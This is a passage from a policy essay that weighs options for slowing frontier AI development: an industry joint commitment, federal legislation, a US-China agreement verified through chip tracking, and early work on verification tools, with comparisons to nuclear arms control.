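The companies could also make a joint promise. A letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) asked the leading laboratories to negotiate a common, externally verifiable framework for slowing down. They could do this faster than a legislature could act, and each would have less reason to fear the others. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that major developers backed Amodei's September appeal. But the companies might need an antitrust exemption, any of them could leave later, and Chinese companies might never join. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* draws on the history of nuclear weapons, biotechnology and lie detectors to argue that self-policing by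 technical experts is "never enough". A joint promise would probably work best as a stopgap.

A law of the kind Amodei wants would outlast a change of chief executive. It would also keep careful American companies from losing ground to careless American ones, though Congress could not make it bind China. Opponents can fairly say that the rules may be out of date by the time they take effect, and that large companies cope with paperwork better than small ones. Congress could answer the first objection by letting an agency update the rules, and the second by covering only the most capable models.

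Only an agreement with China would deal with the rivalry directly, and the most plausible way to verify one is to track chips. Each side would still worry about hidden data centres and cheaper training methods. Inspections might also expose military secrets, a concern that helped to defeat the Baruch Plan. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the major powers will reach an agreement until they share an idea of what stability in AI would mean, and there is little sign yet that they do.

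Governments can work out how to check an agreement before they reach one. This is close to what the employees asked for in July, and people who disagree about the danger can support it, because they can want a brake without agreeing on when to use it. Governments might treat building the tools as a substitute for acting, or use them to spy on competitors, but this still seems the best place to start. In 1946 Oppenheimer's group had about two months to design a system for controlling atomic energy, and relied partly on denatured fuel, which does not work. Governments still have time to test their methods for checking an AI agreement before they have to depend on them.
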